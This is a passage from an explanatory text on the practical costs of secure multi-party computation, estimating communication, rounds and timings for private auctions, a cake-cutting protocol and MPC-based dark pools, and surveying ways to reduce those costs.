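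2. Multiply the count by the number of *field elements* the servers send per multiplication. A field element is a number modulo the prime, so it is as long as the prime. This gives the amount of data, and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send it.
3. Count the rounds that must wait for one another, and multiply by the time a message takes to arrive.

Suppose three servers run a second-price auction with 1,024 bidders, using a 65-bit prime. The tree with the fewest comparisons needs 1,032. Each comparison takes 6,046 multiplications with Nishide and Ohta's method, so the auction takes about 6.2 million. If the servers multiply by plain resharing, they send a total of 6 field elements of about 8 bytes each per multiplication, or 304 megabytes for the auction. Each server sends about 100 megabytes, which takes 0.8 seconds at one gigabit per second.

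The longest chain in this tree has 14 comparisons. Each comparison takes 13 rounds, and the multiplication that carries the larger bid forward takes one more, so the servers go through 196 rounds. Waiting for messages adds about 0.05 seconds if the servers are in the same building and a message takes a quarter of a millisecond, and about 10 seconds if they are on different continents and a message takes 50 milliseconds.

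Servers that are close together therefore gain most from fewer multiplications, while distant servers gain most from fewer rounds. Reducing rounds can, however, require sending too much data. For example, comparing every pair of bids at once would remove much of the waiting, but the servers would have to send 154 gigabytes, which would take about seven minutes.

### More servers, more messages

With plain resharing, n servers send a total of n(n − 1) field elements per multiplication. With Damgård and Nielsen's method, they send 2(n − 1), not counting preparation. The table applies both methods to the auction with 1,024 bidders.

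| Servers | Elements per multiplication, plain resharing | Elements per multiplication, Damgård and Nielsen | Data for the auction, plain resharing | Data for the auction, Damgård and Nielsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.3 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 4.6 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 502 GB | 10 GB |

With the second method, each server sends about two elements per multiplication on average, however many servers there are. The servers can take turns collecting the masked products to spread the load. Each multiplication takes two rounds instead of one, so the servers send less data but wait longer.

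### Testing the cake-cutting theorem

Salman and colleagues state that privacy increases the running time of their cake-cutting mechanism by at most a constant factor and adds communication that grows no faster than the square of the number of participants, n. The participants run the protocol themselves, so n is also the number of servers.

The proof of the second claim allows n² messages for each multiplication or comparison. Its conclusion that the total number of messages grows with n² is based on the argument that the protocol performs about as many operations as the original mechanism. But the total is n² times the number of operations, and the number of operations also grows with n, so the total grows faster than n².

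To build the secret table of who wants which interval, the parties make two comparisons for every combination of person, interval and reported stretch of time. If ten people report five stretches each, their 100 endpoints and the two ends of the day create 101 intervals, so this step takes 10 × 101 × 5 × 2 = 10,100 comparisons. With fifty people, it takes 250,500.

Each comparison also requires more multiplications as more people join. The protocol multiplies amounts of time by n!, which is about 61 bits long for 20 people and 214 for 50, and the prime must be longer still. Nishide and Ohta's method uses 93 multiplications for every bit of the prime. The next table shows what this step requires when the day is divided into 1,000 units.

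| People | Comparisons | Bits in the prime | Data, plain resharing | Data, Damgård and Nielsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,100 | 37 | 14 GB | 3 GB |
| 20 | 40,200 | 77 | 1.1 TB | 0.1 TB |
| 50 | 250,500 | 231 | 381 TB | 15 TB |

Going from 10 people to 50 multiplies the communication for this table by about 26,000 with plain resharing and by about 5,000 with the more efficient method. If communication grew with n², the increase would be 25-fold.

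The factor only has to be divisible by every possible group size, so replacing n! with the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n would reduce the cost. That multiple is about 28 bits long for 20 people and 71 bits for 50.

The claim about running time has a similar problem. Salman and colleagues argue that every secure operation takes a fixed number of rounds, but their division protocol processes the dividend one bit at a time. With a 37-bit prime, it makes 37 comparisons in sequence. Even a fixed number of rounds would not imply a fixed amount of work, because each comparison takes more work as the prime grows.

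#### Where the waiting comes from

Salman and colleagues report no timings, but the same counting method gives a rough estimate of the delay. With ten people and 101 intervals, one pass of the flow step tries 1,010 routes in sequence. For each route, the parties find the smallest of three capacities, which takes two comparisons and two multiplications, or 28 rounds. A pass therefore takes about 28,000 rounds, or 7 seconds if a message takes a quarter of a millisecond and almost 5 minutes if it takes 10 milliseconds. The parties need at least one pass for every group they serve.

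Some of this delay is avoidable. Routes that have no person or interval in common do not affect each other, so the parties can process ten of them at once and finish a pass in a tenth of the rounds.

The amount of computation also depends on how the parties search for the next group. The faster search runs the flow step about 14 times, which takes some 28,000 comparisons. Trying all 1,023 possible groups takes only 1,023 comparisons, which the parties can arrange in a tree. By this count, trying every group takes less computation for up to about fifteen people. Any repair to the greedy flow step would add to the computation in the faster search.

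### Share trading in the dark

The best measurements of private mechanisms come from *dark pools*, private share markets that hide orders until they trade. Investors use them for large orders because other traders move the price when they see one coming. Suppose a client asks a broker to buy 20,000 shares when the exchange offers 5,000 at $49 and 15,000 at $50. An honest broker pays $995,000 for the client's shares, but a dishonest one first buys the 5,000 cheaper shares for itself, then sells them to the client at $50 and keeps $5,000.

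The operator of a dark pool sees every order and can exploit them in similar ways. Botelho da Gama, Cartlidge and colleagues report in *Kicking-the-Bucket* that operators paid the US regulator more than $217 million between 2011 and 2018 to settle cases in which they had misused orders or disadvantaged customers.

Cartlidge, Smart and Talibi Alaoui (2019), in *MPC Joins The Dark Side*, replaced the operator with two or three servers and tested three ways of matching orders. The servers used a 128-bit prime and prepared multiplication triples and random bits beforehand. Each comparison then takes 7 rounds and uses 120 triples and 105 random bits.

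#### Matching orders as they arrive

Most stock exchanges run a *continuous double auction*, in which a new order trades immediately if its price matches a waiting order and otherwise joins a list sorted by price. When orders are secret-shared, the servers must hide the new order's place in the list, so they compare it with every waiting order and rewrite the whole list. Inserting an order into a list of 50 takes 52 comparisons and 561 multiplications. Each comparison uses 120 triples and each multiplication uses one, so the total is 52 × 120 + 561 = 6,801 triples.

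The system handled roughly 10 to 50 orders per second, depending on the length of the list. Cartlidge and colleagues concluded that this type of auction was not yet viable with MPC. An order took about 4 milliseconds in the fastest tests, while in 2017 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange reported a typical order-entry delay of 0.2 milliseconds.

Collecting orders for a while and then trading them all at one price did not help much, because the servers still had to sort every order as it arrived. When run once a second, this auction could handle about 20 buy orders and 20 sell orders.

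#### Matching quantities only

In the third method, *volume matching*, investors submit only quantities, and the price comes from a public exchange. Suppose sellers offer 3, 4 and 5 shares, and buyers want 5, 2, 11 and 1. Sellers offer 12 shares in total and buyers want 19, so 12 shares trade and every seller sells everything. The servers fill the buyers' orders first come, first served, so the buyers get 5, 2, 5 and 0.

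The servers make one comparison to find the smaller total and two for each order. With 500 buyers and 500 sellers, that is 2,001 comparisons and 2,001 separate multiplications, which together use 242,121 triples. Cartlidge and colleagues measured the following times.

| | Two servers | Three servers |
|---|---|---|
| Bids leak if | both collude | two collude |
| Preparation for 1,000 orders | 226 seconds | 4 seconds |
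| Matching 1,000 orders | 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

They judged this fast enough for a real dark pool, where investors trade large blocks and can wait. Both versions detect a malicious server and stop. The two-server version protects the orders even if only one server is honest, but its preparation takes 55 times as long.

The servers processed the orders in sequence, which took 4,509 rounds. In every test with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, matching took about 0.1 milliseconds per round with two servers and 0.2 with three. The servers shared one fast switch. If each message took 10 milliseconds, the same match would take 45 seconds.

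Running totals would remove most of this delay, because the servers can add without exchanging messages. The number of shares left is 12 − 5 = 7 before the second buyer's order, 12 − 5 − 2 = 5 before the third, and 12 − 5 − 2 − 11 = −6 before the fourth. Each buyer gets the smaller of their order and this number, or nothing if it is negative. The servers could compute all these numbers at once and then process every order at the same time, which would take about 18 rounds instead of 4,509 and no more comparisons.

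#### A whole exchange

Cartlidge, Smart and Talibi Alaoui based their next system, described in *Multi-Party Computation Mechanism for Anonymous Equity Block Trading* (2020; journal version 2021), on Turquoise Plato, a dark pool run by the London Stock Exchange Group that handles about 4,500 different shares. Investors there can set a minimum quantity for a trade, which makes matching more complicated.

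The system also hides which stock each order is for. It divides the stocks into groups of 16 and assigns each group to one of 281 separate computations, called engines. Another engine directs incoming orders without revealing where they go. At worst, an engine handles about 8 orders per second with two servers and 5 with three. According to Botelho da Gama and colleagues, this is enough for the real market's traffic. The system matches orders every five seconds.

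#### When the traders run the servers

Critics asked who would operate the servers, since regulators, for example, may not be allowed to take part in trading. In 2022, Botelho da Gama, Cartlidge and colleagues responded in *All for one and one for all* by letting up to 100 members of a dark pool run the computation. They gave each party a rented Amazon machine in the same region and ran the 2019 volume-matching method on 500 buy and 500 sell orders. The table shows matching time in seconds, with preparation time in brackets, by the number of colluding parties the system can withstand.

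| Parties | One colluder | Just under half | All but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 (1.1) | 1.5 (1.1) | 1.7 (224) |
| 20 | 3.1 (5.7) | 8.5 (11) | 4.5 (2,457) |
| 100 | 12 (28) | 134 (184) | 20 (too large to run) |

Going from three parties to 100 with an honest majority made matching 88 times slower. During matching, each party sent data in proportion to the number of colluders the system could withstand, about 12 megabytes for one colluder and 578 megabytes for 49. Including preparation, each of the 100 parties sent about 9 gigabytes.

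With the method in the last column, matching among 100 parties took only 20 seconds even though 99 of them could collude. But the method does much of its work in advance with a form of homomorphic encryption, and above 20 parties this preparation needed more memory than the machines' 32 gigabytes.

The cost in money is modest. At Amazon's prices, one match among 100 parties with an honest majority cost each party about 24 cents, compared with a quarter of a cent each for three parties. Replacing three servers with 100 would therefore raise the members' total cost about 3,000-fold, to some $23 per match. Botelho da Gama and colleagues consider this negligible when a single trade can be worth millions of dollars.

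The speed is also enough for markets such as Liquidnet, where large investors made 7,298 trades in more than 1,000 different shares in February 2017. But members in different countries would have slower connections, so Botelho da Gama and colleagues suggest that each member own a machine in a shared data centre. The members would then have to trust the data centre not to interfere with their machines.

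A single operator could avoid exchanging messages by matching encrypted orders. In SecretMatch, a 2020 system from researchers at J.P. Morgan, this took more than 800 seconds for 1,024 orders. The system also left the decryption key with a single owner instead of splitting it among several parties.

### What it costs to catch a cheat

Protocols that withstand malicious servers are slower than semi-honest ones because they need extra data and checks. In the two-server dark pool, for example, the servers hold shares of a secret key α and, for every shared number, shares of a *tag* equal to α times that number. Suppose α is 30 and the price is 40, with arithmetic modulo 101. The tag is 30 × 40 = 1,200, which is 89 modulo 101. A malicious server can raise the price to 49 by adding 9 to its share of the price, but to pass the check it must also add 9 × 30 to its share of the tag. It does not know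 α, so its chance of guessing the right amount is 1 in 101. With a 128-bit prime as the modulus, the chance is negligible.

The tags double the number of shares each server stores. The servers must also check their triples, since a malicious server could have spoiled one. Each check uses up one triple to test another, so the servers must prepare twice as many as they need. Producing the triples and their tags takes most of the 226 seconds of preparation.

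Detecting a false share takes less work with an honest majority, because the false share does not fit the same polynomial as the others. The servers only have to compare short summaries of what they opened. This is one reason the three-server version needed only 4 seconds of preparation.

#### Comparing protocols on the same machines

Researchers usually test a new protocol on their own choice of tasks, which makes results hard to compare. In *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) ran many protocols in the same software on four tasks: comparing numbers, sorting, multiplying matrices, and adding up products of pairs of numbers. They varied the number of inputs, the length of the numbers, the number of parties and the connection speed (1 to 20 gigabits per second).

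No protocol was best at everything. Protocols that work on individual bits suit comparisons, and those that work on whole numbers suit sums and products. An auction, which compares bids, may therefore need a different protocol from a vote count, which adds votes. A slower connection can also change which protocol is fastest.

Protocols that assume an honest majority scaled better with the number of inputs and parties. Those that withstand a malicious majority can run out of network capacity, except on tasks that consist mostly of arithmetic. De Viti and colleagues say that a faster network can offset part of the overhead of malicious security, but that whether this is worthwhile depends on the application.

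#### Auctions in 2026

Outside MPC, *Tulva* (2026) presents a system for fully homomorphic encryption in which several parties share the decryption key. It includes a first-price auction that compares every bid with every other. With 100 bidders, this takes 9,900 encrypted comparisons, plus 200 operations to find the winner and the price. A tree would need only 99 comparisons, but in seven successive stages. Comparing every pair suits a computer with many processors, which can make the comparisons at the same time. The auction also assumes that no two bids are equal.

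Zero-knowledge proofs take far less computation. In *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026), the proof for the auction phase takes 13 milliseconds to make on a laptop and less than one millisecond to check. A separate proof of a bidder's eligibility takes 47 milliseconds with 256 possible bidders and 159 milliseconds with four billion. These proofs cannot replace the servers when nobody is allowed to see all the bids, because whoever makes a proof about the bids has to know them.

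### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Prepare in advance

Wang and colleagues note that preparing for comparisons can take several times, or even dozens of times, as much work as making them. Markets that close overnight can do this preparation then. If two servers match 1,000 orders for one share every five minutes during an eight-hour day, preparing for the 96 matches takes about six hours.

With 20 parties and protection against all but one of them, the same preparation takes 65 hours, so each party would need about five machines working through the night. The organisers also have to guess how many orders will arrive the next day, because the servers cannot match more than they have prepared for. This is less of a problem when most of the parties are honest. In the 2022 tests, three parties took about a second to prepare for a match, so they could do it just before each one.

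#### Use fewer servers

De Viti and colleagues advise choosing the smallest group that gives enough protection. Organisers who want many members to take part can rotate the job, so that three or five members run the servers for a month and then hand over to others. Members would still have to trust the current group not to collude.

#### Combine rounds, within limits

Software can merge independent operations into a single exchange of messages, but the servers must then keep all the unfinished calculations in memory. In *How To Scale Multi-Party Computation*, Keller made a simple example run four times as fast by balancing the number of exchanges against memory use.

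#### Use a coarser grid

When many farmers took part in the Danish sugar beet auction, converting their encrypted lists took longer than searching for the price. With 1,000 possible prices instead of 4,000, each list would have been a quarter as long, but the search would still have needed about 10 comparisons, down from about 12. Having fewer possible prices would have made the final price less exact.

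A fixed grid saves more work in cake cutting. Suppose ten people book a machine in quarter-hours, rounding their wishes to fit the day's 96 slots. Each person submits a 1 for every slot they want and a 0 for the others. These lists form the secret table that would otherwise take 10,100 comparisons to build. The servers only have to check that the 960 entries are bits, which takes one multiplication per entry. Because the slots are public, the way the pieces arrive also no longer reveals where other people's wishes begin and end.

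Botelho da Gama and colleagues apply the idea to quantities in *Kicking-the-Bucket*, where all orders in a match have the same size. If that size is 100 shares, an investor who wants to sell 730 submits seven orders and keeps 30 shares. The servers do not have to check whether quantities are valid, but they process more orders because large orders are split into several small ones.

#### Choose a mechanism made of sums

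The largest savings can come from changing the mechanism. In volume matching, the servers first total the buy and sell volumes, which requires no messages between them, and then use a single comparison to find the smaller side. Everyone on that side trades in full, so the newer version in *Kicking-the-Bucket* opens all their orders at once instead of testing each one. With three servers, it matched 1,000 orders in 0.36 seconds instead of 0.9 and hid whether each order was to buy or to sell.

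Volume matching is fast because it does not have to find a price. Investors cannot set a limit, such as selling only above $50, and the market serves them in order of arrival, regardless of how much each values the trade. Volume matching also takes its price from an exchange with public orders, so it cannot replace that exchange.
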